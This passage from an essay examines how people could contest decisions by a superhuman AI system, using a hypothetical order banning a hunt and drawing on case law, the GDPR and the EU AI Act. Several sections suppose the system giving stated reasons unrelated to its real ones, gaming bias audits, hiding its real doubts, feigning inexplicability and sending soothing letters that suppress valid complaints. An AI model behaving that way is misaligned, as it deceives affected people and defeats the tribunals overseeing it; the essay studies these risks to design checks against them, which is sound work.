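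Other breaches, such as a skipped test of the system's model of the animals, leave traces only in the states' own files. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator of an AI system should have to prove that a decision complied with the relevant norms. This suits the hunters, because the states hold the files. The hunters would point to a promise, and the states would have to show that they kept it.

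The system could answer that the breach was harmless and that a fresh decision would be the same. The tribunal might still make the states repeat the procedure properly, partly because nobody outside the system can confirm that the breach was harmless.

A vague promise gives the hunters little to challenge. Yudkowsky's AI is meant to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and the hunters couldn't use a calendar or staff list to show that it acted on too little agreement. The states might also follow a bad procedure perfectly. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has the same limit, since it holds decision-makers to their own principles and sets aside challenges to those principles.

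### Different treatment of like cases

Suppose a people on the next coast hunts the same animals in the same numbers, and the system lets them continue. To challenge this difference in treatment, the hunters need to know about the other case and have some reason to think it is relevantly similar.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies the same idea to AI models whose answers people cannot verify, including chess programs stronger than any human. The method is to look for answers that break a rule that any correct set of answers would satisfy. Proving that a model never breaks such a rule is hard for most rules, but a challenger needs only one counterexample to show that it sometimes does.

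The system will probably answer that the cases differ. Sometimes they do, even when they look almost identical. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two loan applicants, aged 17 and 18, whom a bank may rightly treat differently because only the older is legally an adult. A superhuman system could always find some difference between two coasts, and the hunters might be unable to judge whether it mattered.

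If the cases really are alike, the system has decided at least one of them wrongly, but it may not be the one being challenged. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" when there is a wrong decision in its neighbourhood, and they stress that the decision itself may still be correct. The hunters could win their argument about consistency, and the system could respond by stopping both hunts.

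The tribunal can avoid this problem by altering the hunters' own case. Huang and Grote discuss a job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white. Since everything else about him stays the same, he has evidence that his race affected the decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that needs only two queries per decision. The audit shows a rejected candidate how many points he lost to proxies for protected characteristics, and whether he would have advanced without that loss. The tribunal could give the system the hunters' case with only their citizenship changed. If the order disappeared, the tribunal would have grounds to suspect that the system favoured the people who paid for it.

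A single test of this kind may miss the bias. Huang and Grote note that changing only a rejected applicant's race, or only his sex, might not reverse the decision, while changing both would. With ten suspect characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test. A system that recognised the test could also answer the altered case in whatever way made it look fair.

People could also have the same case decided again by other versions of the system. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Suppose 100 equally good versions consider the hunt, and 70 order it to stop while 30 allow it. If the hunt should stop, 30 versions are wrong, and if it should continue, 70 are. Either way, a version chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues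 prove this in general, and they think people should learn how much the models disagreed about them. The hunters would not have to understand any of the versions, though somebody would have to pay for them. If all 100 agreed, the hunters could not use disagreement to challenge the decision, even though the versions might share a mistake.

### Failed predictions

A challenger must know what the system predicted and be able to see what happened. If the two-page summary includes a forecast that the herd will double within five years after the hunt ends, the hunters are well placed to notice if it shrinks instead.

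The system could answer that the herd would have shrunk even more without the order, which is the difficulty Rost raised about judging its record. It could also say that it gave the forecast a 90% chance of being right and was unlucky. One failure is weak evidence against that reply. But if 30 of 100 separate forecasts at 90% had failed, rather than the expected 10 or so, luck would be a very poor explanation.

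A long record of failures would count against the system without showing which orders were wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* observes that people can judge a chess program's decisions as a whole once the game ends, but that this makes it hard to find flaws in individual decisions before then. A forecast may also be proved wrong too late to help the hunters. After five years without a hunt, some of the old hunters would be dead and their grandchildren would not have learned to hunt.

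The states could make this ground for challenge more useful by requiring the system to publish dated forecasts about things the hunters can observe. But the system might choose forecasts that are sure to come true, and no prediction about the herd follows from the claim that killing the animals is wrong.

### First-person testimony

The person affected can supply some facts more easily than anyone else. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model has learned that vegans tend to get less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. If the model is 95% accurate, he has to show that he probably belongs to the 5% it gets wrong, and his diagnosis lets him do so without disputing the model's general accuracy.

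A hunter could similarly tell the tribunal that the hunt is the only time her scattered people meet, or that her grandchildren learn their language there. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information "overruling evidence" when it would reverse a decision that was correct on the facts already considered. They rely on the principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They also prove that if a system makes the best possible use of its evidence, more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

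The challenger usually has to explain why her evidence matters, which is difficult. Yaojun needs to know about iron, anaemia and his own disease. Huang and Grote compare people in his position to a patient with a headache, who knows more about her habits than her doctor does but cannot tell which one is causing the pain. The hunters don't know how the system would use what they say. The tribunal could require the system to reconsider the order with their testimony included, but could not easily tell whether it had given the testimony serious weight.

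The system may answer that it already knew all this. That reply would be more plausible if the testimony came from a citizen, whose mind the system has modelled, than from the hunters. Testimony from outsiders may therefore be worth more. But even if the system had missed something important, the hunters' evidence would show only what they stand to lose, not that their loss outweighs the animals' suffering.

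### How other proposals list the grounds

*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) proposes five grounds for contesting AI systems that claim to make moral decisions. The ethical ground covers harmful consequences, breaches of duties and violations of ethical principles. The epistemological ground covers false, missing or biased information, as when a robot vacuum cleaner hurts a pet turtle after mistaking it for a pest. The explainable ground applies when the system cannot explain its decision, and the empirical ground applies when the decision has unintended results. The evaluative ground applies when people cannot give feedback, intervene or override the system.

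Dignum and colleagues assume that outsiders can see only what goes into a system and what comes out. An appeal may challenge the input, the output or the algorithm as a whole, and they list seven kinds of argument it could use. The table shows where the hunters' complaints would fit in each scheme.

| The hunters' complaint | Aijaz | Dignum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The base excludes us | Ethical, or epistemological if the data are unrepresentative | Values, such as fairness |
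| The facts about us are false | Epistemological | Factual errors, wrong categories |
| The states broke their procedure | Ethical, as a breach of duty | Norms that the institution misapplied |
| Others like us may go on hunting | Epistemological, if biased data are to blame | Similarity to another case |
| The prediction failed | Empirical | No argument of its own |
| You have not heard what we would lose | Epistemological, as missing information | No argument of its own |

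Aijaz's ethical ground would also let the hunters attack the order directly, since they could use any valid ethical theory that accounts for the relevant information and does not spread personal bias. But the states could defend the order with another theory. Her explainable ground resembles the complaint drawn from Estlund and shares its weakness of applying to every incomprehensible decision. She considers the evaluative ground the most important because she holds that human decisions must take precedence over the system's, a claim that builders of a value settlement would dispute.

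Dignum and colleagues test decisions against requirements that the parties have agreed on, so that they don't have to choose an ethical theory. But the hunters and the states might not agree on any requirements. In an appeal, the institution and the challenger take turns disputing each other's arguments, and the first who fails to produce a strong enough reply loses. This is also a problem, because a superhuman system arguing for the states would rarely be short of a reply. However, Dignum and colleagues generally give the most strength to arguments that rest on perceived facts, such as the date of birth on an identity card, so the hunters would do best with complaints that can be settled with a calendar or a headcount.

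Other researchers study how to build systems that people can contest. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises a procedure by Lyons and colleagues, in which people receive notice of a decision and their right to contest it, along with an explanation, a way to start a challenge, and a review. A system that people cannot understand could provide all of this except a usable explanation.

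People disagree about how much that omission matters. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, write that "without explainability, contestation becomes arbitrary". They score systems from 0 to 1 on eight weighted properties, including traceability, independent audits and ease of complaint. Explainability has a weight of 0.30 and the quality of explanations another 0.07, so a system that explained nothing could still score 0.63 if it were perfect in every other respect. They give only 0.551 to a hospital system that reads chest X-rays and marks the areas behind its diagnosis, partly because patients have no way to challenge it. The weights are a matter of judgement, but by this measure good procedures can make up for much missing explanation. Moreira and colleagues also accept that systems may be partly contestable without full explanations,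 through outcomes and audits of patterns.

### What an objection is worth as evidence

A hunter might have none of these grounds and just say the order is wrong. Her objection can still be evidence if people object more often to wrong decisions than to right ones. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, and the people affected object to 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 are wrong and 80 of those draw an objection, while 9,900 are right and 990 of those do. So 80 of the 1,070 decisions that draw an objection are wrong, or about 7.5%, compared with 1% of all decisions. An objection is therefore evidence of error even if the objector gives no reason.

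The tribunal could then order a stay, which postpones the decision while somebody reviews it. Stays would cause 990 needless delays for every 80 wrong decisions caught, so a stay is worthwhile if carrying out a wrong decision does more than about 12.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. This assumes that the review finds every error. If it found only half of them, the threshold would be about 25 times.

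Each further objection multiplies the odds of error by eight, as long as the objectors judge independently:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Independent objections | Chance that this one is wrong | Cost ratio above which a stay is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 7.5% | 12.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 39% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.64% | 156 |

A second objection is much stronger evidence if it is independent of the first. If a second hunter objects only because the first one did, the chance that the decision is wrong stays at 7.5%. If she only partly follows his lead, she might object after he does 90% of the time when the decision is wrong and 70% of the time when it is right. Her objection would then raise the chance only to 9.4%, far below the 39% for independent objections. A petition with 4,000 signatures may be no stronger evidence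 than one objection if everybody signed because a leader asked them to. The tribunal would learn more from a few people with different interests who had reached the same view separately, such as a hunter and a biologist from one of the funding states.

The hunters would probably object to any order that ended their hunt, even a justified one, and the tribunal learns nothing from an objection that people make equally often to right and wrong decisions. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, 2025) study how to draw conclusions from reports of harm when people may report too much or too little. They warn that the rates of true and false reports are "not directly estimable from reporting data", so the 80% and 10% in the example would have to come from another source.

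Their solution is to look at which groups report more than their share. Suppose outsiders are 10% of the people affected by the system's decisions but make 17.5% of the objections, or 1.75 times their share. If outsiders are at most 25% more likely than average to object to a given amount of harm, then by Dai and colleagues' reasoning they suffer wrong decisions at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. No single outsider could discover this from her own case. When Dai and colleagues tested the method on real data about mortgages and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using only a fraction of the data that first revealed them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) suggests that such a finding could prompt further inquiry once the reports are strong enough to reject the hypothesis of no unfairness.

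Whether a tribunal can reasonably ignore a single objection depends on the system's error rate. If the system is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the tribunal can ignore the objection unless a wrongful decision would be more than about 1,250 times as harmful as a delay. If the system is wrong once in 100, the tribunal should pay attention when a wrongful decision would be more than about 12.5 times as harmful. Someone other than the system has to establish the error rate, because otherwise the system would be deciding how much weight complaints against it deserve.

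Inspectors would need to check about 30,000 decisions and find no mistakes before they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000. They would also need to know the right answers, which may be impossible for questions of value. Until someone has done this work, a tribunal might consider error rates of one in 100 and one in 10,000 equally likely. It should then start from their average, about 0.5%. A single objection would raise the chance of error to 3.9%, and a stay would be worthwhile if a wrong decision would do about 25 times as much harm as the delay. That ratio is much closer to the one for the unreliable system than to the one for the reliable system.

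## What reasons would be owed, and could people use them?

Most of the complaints the hunters could make depend on facts the states hold, such as the figures the system used. The hunters will also want to know why it ordered them to stop. A duty to give reasons would help them decide whether to challenge the order, and it would give the tribunal something to review. It might also discipline the decision-maker, since an official who has to write out her reasons sometimes finds she has no evidence for something she took for granted.

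One set of reasons may not serve all these purposes. A hunter deciding whether to complain needs a short account in her own language, well before the deadline. The tribunal needs more detail, and it can read material that the states refuse to publish. A duty to give reasons disciplines the system only if it affects what the system decides. The duty may have no effect if the system decides first and then writes an explanation for readers who cannot check it.

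Judges and legislators have set out what reasons some decision-makers owe. They had in mind human officials, or software far simpler than a superhuman AI, and in their tests they assume that readers can understand certain things.

### Reasons for a value judgement

In the House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), Lord Brown summarised decades of English case law on when a planning inspector's reasons are good enough. The case depended on a value judgement. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, had lived since 1985 without planning permission in a mobile home on her own land in the Green Belt, where planning policy protects the countryside from building. National policy allowed such a home only in "very special circumstances" that clearly outweighed the harm.

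An inspector gave Mrs Porter planning permission for her home because she was a Gypsy, she was seriously ill and no other site was free. He made the permission personal to her, so the home would have to be removed when she no longer needed it. The local council challenged the permission in court. The Court of Appeal cancelled it, partly because it wanted "a much fuller analysis" of why her hardship should override the policy. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, sided with Mrs Porter and found the inspector's reasons clear and ample.

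According to Lord Brown, reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the official decided as he did, and what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not mention every consideration, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether he made a legal error, such as misunderstanding a policy. Judges have continued to use this summary, for example in *Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government v Proudfoot Properties Ltd*.

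The system could meet much of this standard in a few lines. It could write that the hunt kills 90 animals a year, that each suffers for some time, that the hunters would lose meat and a yearly gathering, and that the suffering outweighs those losses. Mrs Porter's inspector did little more than list the facts that mattered to him and state his conclusion, without a formula for weighing illness against countryside. Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided differently, but thought there was "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

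Readers of the inspector's letter could also compare his weighing with their own, because they know what it is to be ill or to fear losing a home. The hunters could do the same if the system's reasons really were the animals' suffering and the loss of the meat. If the order depended on a consideration no human has grasped, the system could name it, but the hunters still would not understand why they had lost.

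Lord Brown also assumed that readers would be well informed. Inspectors can keep their letters short because the parties already know the issues and arguments from taking part in the appeal. The hunters had no similar process, and nobody presented the arguments to them before the system decided, so they would learn less from a letter of the same length.

The enormous consequences of a value settlement would not by themselves entitle anyone to fuller reasons. In an earlier case that Lord Brown followed, Lord Bridge firmly rejected the idea that the standard rises with the importance of the decision. The detail required depends on the nature of the issues. Under this rule, inspectors don't have to write longer reasons just because a lot of money is at stake, but legislators might not want to keep it for decisions that bind everyone.

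English law also requires challengers to show that the poor reasons substantially prejudiced them. Lord Bridge gave three ways in which this normally happens:

- The reasons are so obscure that people cannot tell whether the decision was within the official's legal powers.
- A developer who has lost cannot judge whether a different plan would succeed.
- An opponent of the development cannot see how the decision will affect later applications.

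The hunters could complain of all three. They may not know whether the system has any authority over hunting, whether it would allow a smaller hunt, or whether it will forbid their fishing next. A person can learn from a single sentence that the system would allow a hunt of 30 animals, even if she never understands why it chose that limit. The states might reply that a bad explanation did the hunters no harm because they could not have followed a good one, but that reply is wrong for these three questions.

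### Explanations of automated decisions in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not list them, but the regulation's preamble suggests similar ones.

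Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already told her enough. She was still trying to enforce it when the case reached the Court of Justice.

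The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It tied this right to the power to contest an automated decision, since people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision before they challenge it do not get the full protection the law intends.

A company cannot meet this duty with a complicated formula or a description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot excuse itself by saying that the process is too complex to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

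The states could not meet this test by publishing all four million steps. The two-page summary would be short enough, but it would have to describe the principles that the system actually applied. The Court assumed that every automated decision has an explanation that is both accurate and intelligible, which is reasonable for a credit score. But if the principles behind the order are incomprehensible, no explanation can be both, and the states would break the rule whatever they gave the hunters.

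The ruling deals better with secrecy. A company that relies on a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally refused access in such cases, and the Court held that no country may decide in advance how to balance secrecy against access. If the states refused to publish part of the system's reasoning, a tribunal with the same power could read it and decide what the hunters needed.

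The GDPR may protect outsiders less than it protects people in the extrapolation base. A citizen of a funding state could ask how the system used its model of his mind, which is highly personal data. The system made no such models of the hunters. If it based the order on the number of animals and general facts about the hunters' people, it may have processed little information about any identifiable hunter. The hunters would then have a weaker claim than the citizen to an explanation under this law.

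### The AI Act and its starting date

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, whether or not personal data is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A guide for organisations, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions.

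Under Article 86, the organisation that uses the AI owes the explanation. Suppose an official in one of the funding states signs the order after reading the system's advice. He could truthfully explain the AI's role by writing that it recommended the order and that he always follows its recommendations. The main elements of the decision would be harder to explain, because he may understand them no better than the hunters do. The article depends on somebody between the AI and the affected person knowing enough to explain the decision.

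This right, set out in Article 86, appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, though this is not entirely clear. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows the same change. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended version of the EU AI Act's *Article 113* makes no exception for it.

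A company could argue that the right has no practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Most of the Act also does not apply to systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A person who asks for an explanation today may therefore first have to argue that she is entitled to one.

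### Contesting decisions in the United States

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, on top of rules about how organisations design and test their systems. They base this right on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must treat people fairly before it takes something important from them. They classify rights to contest by whether they consist of precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they emphasise procedure or give people substantive rights.

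People who cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision can enforce a precise rule more easily than a standard. A rule might require the states to reply within 30 days and list every fact about the hunters that the system used. The hunters could check compliance with a calendar and a checklist. A standard that requires a "meaningful" explanation would require more, but the hunters and the states would then argue about what counts as meaningful, and the states would have the superhuman AI to help them. But the states could comply fully with a precise rule without telling the hunters anything useful.

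Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports the recommendations of a workshop on AI in American government. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities and needs intensive daily help, described how hard it was to challenge the Idaho agency that runs her health programme after it automated its assessments of people's needs. The workshop's organisers blame such difficulties on opaque letters, trade secrets and the unequal resources of citizens and governments.

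The organisers say the opportunity to challenge a decision must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". An explanation that would satisfy an engineer might therefore fail the person who receives it. On a point the European rules leave open, they think contestability is difficult but possible for advanced systems, and that the government should not use a technique incompatible with it for decisions about individuals.

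In the case of the hunt, this would stop the states from enforcing any order that the system could not explain to the people bound by it, even if the order was right. The workshop's organisers could accept this more easily than the states could, because an agency that gives up one program for assessing care needs can usually find another way to assess them. The states might have no other way to get the judgement they built the system for.

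Another, less drastic recommendation is that the factors in an automated system should never replace the criteria in the law. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", applicants must be free to prove necessity with evidence that the program does not use. If the states adopted a law allowing any hunt that a people needs for its food, the hunters could prove their need in their own way, without having to study how the system measured it.

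### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

All of these tests lose much of their value if the explanation is false. The operative reasons for a decision, meaning the considerations that produced it, may differ from the reasons people hear afterwards. In a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain facts about her, and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. Yet the assessment it gave the phone company led to her rejection. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

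CK could tell that something was wrong because the explanation pointed to the opposite result. A superhuman AI would be unlikely to make that mistake. It could write a summary that fully supported its order but had nothing to do with why it gave the order.

In CK's case, the Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what she would need. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list, and it held that a bare formula would not be an adequate explanation. But checking an explanation against other decisions does not depend on the formula.

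Suppose that, according to the summary, the system forbids any hunt that causes serious suffering unless the hunters would otherwise go hungry. The tribunal could pick 20 of the system's other decisions about hunting and check whether they fit this principle. If the principle were a pretence that happened to fit 60% of decisions, the chance of it fitting all 20 would be about 1 in 27,000. The system would have to state its principle before it learned which decisions the tribunal had picked, because otherwise it could write one to match them.

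A principle can fit the decisions without being the reason for them. Perhaps the system forbids hunts by people outside the funding states, and those hunts also happen to cause the most suffering. Preventing suffering and favouring the funding states would then both fit the decisions, and the tribunal would have to look for cases where the two principles give different results, such as a cruel hunt by citizens of those states or a painless one by outsiders. It needs to suspect favouritism before it can look for them, and the hunters can help because they have a strong motive to think of discreditable explanations.

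The tribunal could also change the facts it gives the system, as the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores. If the animals' suffering is an operative reason, the system might lift the order when told that the animals die painlessly. If it keeps the order, the stated reason may be false, or it may be true and the order may also rest on a second reason that would be enough alone, such as the decline of the herd. The tribunal would then have to change several facts at once, as in the tests for bias.

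The hunters can use these tests without anyone having to read the reasoning. The tests show only what the order depends on, so they can expose a false explanation but cannot establish whether a true one justifies the order.

### Learning the reasons

People may be unable to understand an explanation even if it is true. Teaching would solve this problem if the system's reasons resembled Yudkowsky's medium-distance wishes, which people could understand after extended education and argument. It would not solve it if the reasons resembled his long-distance wishes, which people's present selves would find incomprehensible.

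Nobody can tell in advance whether people can learn the reasons, and the only convincing proof that they can is that somebody has. A hunter who has studied for a year without understanding may need another year, or may be trying to learn something that no human can. The states would be tempted to say that every hunter who failed just needed more time, and the hunters could claim that anything they found difficult was impossible to learn.

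Not every hunter has to take the course. If it took 400 hours, teaching all 4,000 would take 1.6 million hours, whereas teaching ten chosen by the others would take only 4,000. The ten would have to finish before the order took effect. The states should presumably pay, since Chomanski's objection to the consultation reachable only by helicopter applies equally to an education that nobody can afford. The other hunters would have to trust the ten, but they would at least know them, and the ten would have as much to lose as anyone else.

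The students would also have to show that they had learned something, not just that they felt they understood. The tribunal could give them 20 new cases and ask whether the system would allow or forbid each hunt. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A student who did this well would have learned something about how the system decides.

But she might not know whether it decides correctly. A chess student who has learned an unfamiliar idea from a computer can try it in her own games and see whether she wins more often. The hunters have no such test for an idea about what animals are owed. A student could learn to apply the system's principle perfectly, as an anthropologist learns the rules of a religion she does not believe in.

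If only the system understands its reasons, the hunters must learn them from the party they are complaining about. It would choose the examples, the order of the lessons and which objections to discuss. If the hunters fully agreed with the system after 400 hours of lessons, it might be because they understood its reasons or because they had heard only one side. One precaution would be to let them question people who had studied the same material and rejected the conclusion, if any existed.

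### Persuasive explanations of bad decisions

Lord Bridge worried that a strict duty to give reasons might test officials on their "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". He wanted to protect honest officials who write badly. The danger with a superhuman AI is that readers accept its bad decisions along with its good ones because it writes so well.

How much people learn from finding an explanation convincing depends on how often explanations of wrong decisions also convince them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a system's decisions are wrong, and that people accept 90% of its explanations when the decision is right.

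| Explanations of wrong decisions that readers accept | Chance that a decision is wrong after a reader accepts the explanation |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 10% |

Readers in the first row can rely considerably on their own judgement. Those in the last row learn nothing from being convinced, though it may feel the same to them as it does to readers in the first. A system's developers could unintentionally push readers towards the last row by training it to write explanations that people rate highly. This training would reward the system for every reader it convinced, including those who should have objected.

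Persuasive explanations could also keep people from challenging decisions. In the earlier example of objections as evidence, the tribunal heard about 80 of the system's 100 wrong decisions. Suppose the system sends everyone a soothing letter that persuades three quarters of the objectors not to object, whether or not they were right. The tribunal would then hear about only 20 wrong decisions. Each remaining objection would be as reliable as before, so the tribunal couldn't tell from the complaints that 60 more wrong decisions had gone unchallenged. The states could cite the fall in complaints as a sign that the system was improving.

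In such a case, people would be better off with a bare list of facts than with a fluent explanation. A hunter who reads only that the system counted 900 animals will notice that the count is wrong, but she may miss the error if the figure appears in a moving passage about each animal's suffering.

The states could measure the problem before they let the system issue orders. *Challenging the Machine* recommends that governments stress-test the ways of contesting a system on realistic cases before using it. To test explanations, they could ask the system to justify decisions they know are wrong, then mix these justifications with its explanations of sound decisions. Readers who could not tell the two apart should not treat such explanations as evidence that a decision is sound. The testers would have to use subjects where they knew the right answers, such as medicine or accounting, and readers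 might do worse on questions of value.

### What a workable duty could demand

Some parts of a duty to give reasons would still apply even if the hunters could not follow the reasoning as a whole. The states could owe them an explanation in layers, each written for readers with a different amount of time and skill. The two-page summary has about 40 sentences. Each could refer to 100 sentences in a longer document, and each of those to 1,000 of the four million steps.

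| Layer | Length | Main readers | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 40 sentences | Every hunter | The order and its date, the facts about the hunters, what would change the result, and how to complain |
| Statement of reasons | 4,000 sentences | The tribunal and people helping the hunters | The main issues, the conclusion on each, and the reasons for it |
| Full record | 4 million steps | Inspectors, with secret parts open to the tribunal | Everything the system relied on |

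A hunter who doubted one sentence of the notice could, in about three hours, read the 100 sentences behind it, pick the one that seemed weakest, and read its 1,000 steps. The notice draws on the Court of Justice's view that explanations should be concise and tell people what would have changed the result. The statement of reasons serves the same purpose as an inspector's letter.

For layers to help, the system would have to declare in advance which reasons the order depends on. Otherwise, it could abandon any sentence that somebody refuted. If the hunters disproved one of the declared reasons, the system would have to reconsider the order and could not defend its original decision with new reasons. This would fix a weakness of the two-page summary, which the hunters could refute without refuting the reasoning behind the order. But it would also give the system a motive to call every reason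 dispensable. The tribunal could test that claim by removing several reasons at once.

Not all reasoning can be divided in this way. Someone might understand each of the 1,000 steps behind a sentence and still not understand the sentence itself, as happens with the long chess endings. The layers make it easier to find local errors, such as a wrong figure or a step that does not follow, but they are less help to a hunter who objects to the argument as a whole.

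The duty could also require predictions that follow from the stated reasons. If the system says it forbade the hunt because of the animals' suffering, it should also be able to predict how it would decide if the hunters adopted a painless method. The hunters could then apply with such a method and compare the decision with the prediction. A failed prediction would count directly against the explanation, whereas a forecast about the herd tests the system's knowledge of the herd. The hunters also would not have to wait five years for the result.

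Third, the system would have to list the points it is least certain about, so that the tribunal would know where to spend its limited time. The list would also allow a check that requires only multiplication. Suppose the order depends on five assumptions, all of which must be true, and the system gives each a 90% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. If the system still claimed to be 95% sure of its reasoning, it would owe the tribunal an explanation.

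The system might list only harmless doubts, so the tribunal could compare the list with the points on which independently trained versions of the system disagree. If 40 of 100 versions rejected an assumption missing from the list, the tribunal would have found a weak point and a reason to distrust the list.

Finally, the system should admit when people can follow its reasoning for an order only up to a certain point and no human has ever understood the rest. This admission would not satisfy the Court of Justice, which does not accept complexity as an excuse. But the tribunal would then know to stop asking why the order is right and ask why anyone should trust the system on the part no one understands. If the system gave a false explanation instead, the tribunal would not know it needed to ask this.

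Whether the system honestly admits that it cannot explain a passage will depend on the consequences of admitting it. If every admission cancelled the order, the states would have a strong motive to build a system that always found something plausible to say. If admissions had no consequences, the system could make one whenever an explanation would be embarrassing. The tribunal could discourage false admissions by having inspectors study a sample of the passages that the system called inexplicable. If they understood 10 out of 50, the system would have been withholding explanations that it owed. If they understood none, that would be some evidence of its honesty, although they might not have studied the passages for long enough.

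## Can an advocate contest for someone who cannot follow the case?

The hunters might do better if somebody argued for them. British law already provides advocates for two groups who cannot contest a decision themselves: people the government bars from seeing the evidence against them, and people who lack the mental capacity to make the decision. Clients in both groups know or understand only part of the case.

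### Arguing against secret evidence

A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who represents someone in the secret part of a court case. The House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) concerned control orders, which restricted the movements of people whom the Home Secretary suspected of terrorism. AF and two other men complained that judges had relied on evidence the men could not see. A hearing on a control order went as follows:

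1. The Home Secretary had to disclose everything relevant, but could ask the court for permission to withhold some of it.
2. The court considered this request without the suspect or his lawyers. If disclosure would harm the public interest, the court had to let her withhold the material, though it also had to consider ordering a summary for the suspect.
3. The special advocate could talk freely to the suspect until he received the secret material. After that, he needed the court's permission.
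4. In the closed hearing, the special advocate argued for more disclosure, questioned the government's witnesses and made the suspect's case.
5. If the Home Secretary refused to hand over something she was supposed to disclose, the court could stop her from relying on it.

A special advocate can do a good deal without the client's help. In an earlier case, Mr Justice Ouseley wrote that cross-examination can usually deal with unreliable evidence, contradictions, possible innocent explanations and the strength of the case overall. But the advocate cannot supply facts that only the client knows. In a ruling that the Lords followed, the European Court of Human Rights gave the example of a man alleged to have attended a terrorist training camp at a particular place between particular dates. He can tell his advocate where he really was, but if the government alleges only that he is a terrorist,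 he can do little more than deny it.

The Lords therefore held that the government must tell a suspect enough about the allegations, which lawyers call the gist, for him to give his advocate effective instructions. The government may keep its sources and the details secret, but if the suspect hears only general assertions and the case against him rests decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair however strong that evidence is.

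Lord Phillips did not think this rule was needed to get the right result in most cases. He supported it partly because judges cannot always tell an overwhelming case from one the suspect could explain away, and partly because suspects, their families and the public will resent unexplained penalties. Lord Hoffmann accepted the rule only because the UK was bound by the European Court. In his experience, evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is.

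The hunters could use a gist in the same way as the man accused of visiting the camp. If they learn that the system counted 900 animals a year, they can tell their advocate that the figure is 90. But if nobody can put the decisive reason into words they understand, the hearing would be unfair by the standard in *AF*, even if the reason was excellent. Baroness Hale observed in an earlier case that governments elsewhere, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they first thought. Similar pressure might get the states to reveal more, but it would not help the hunters understand such a reason.

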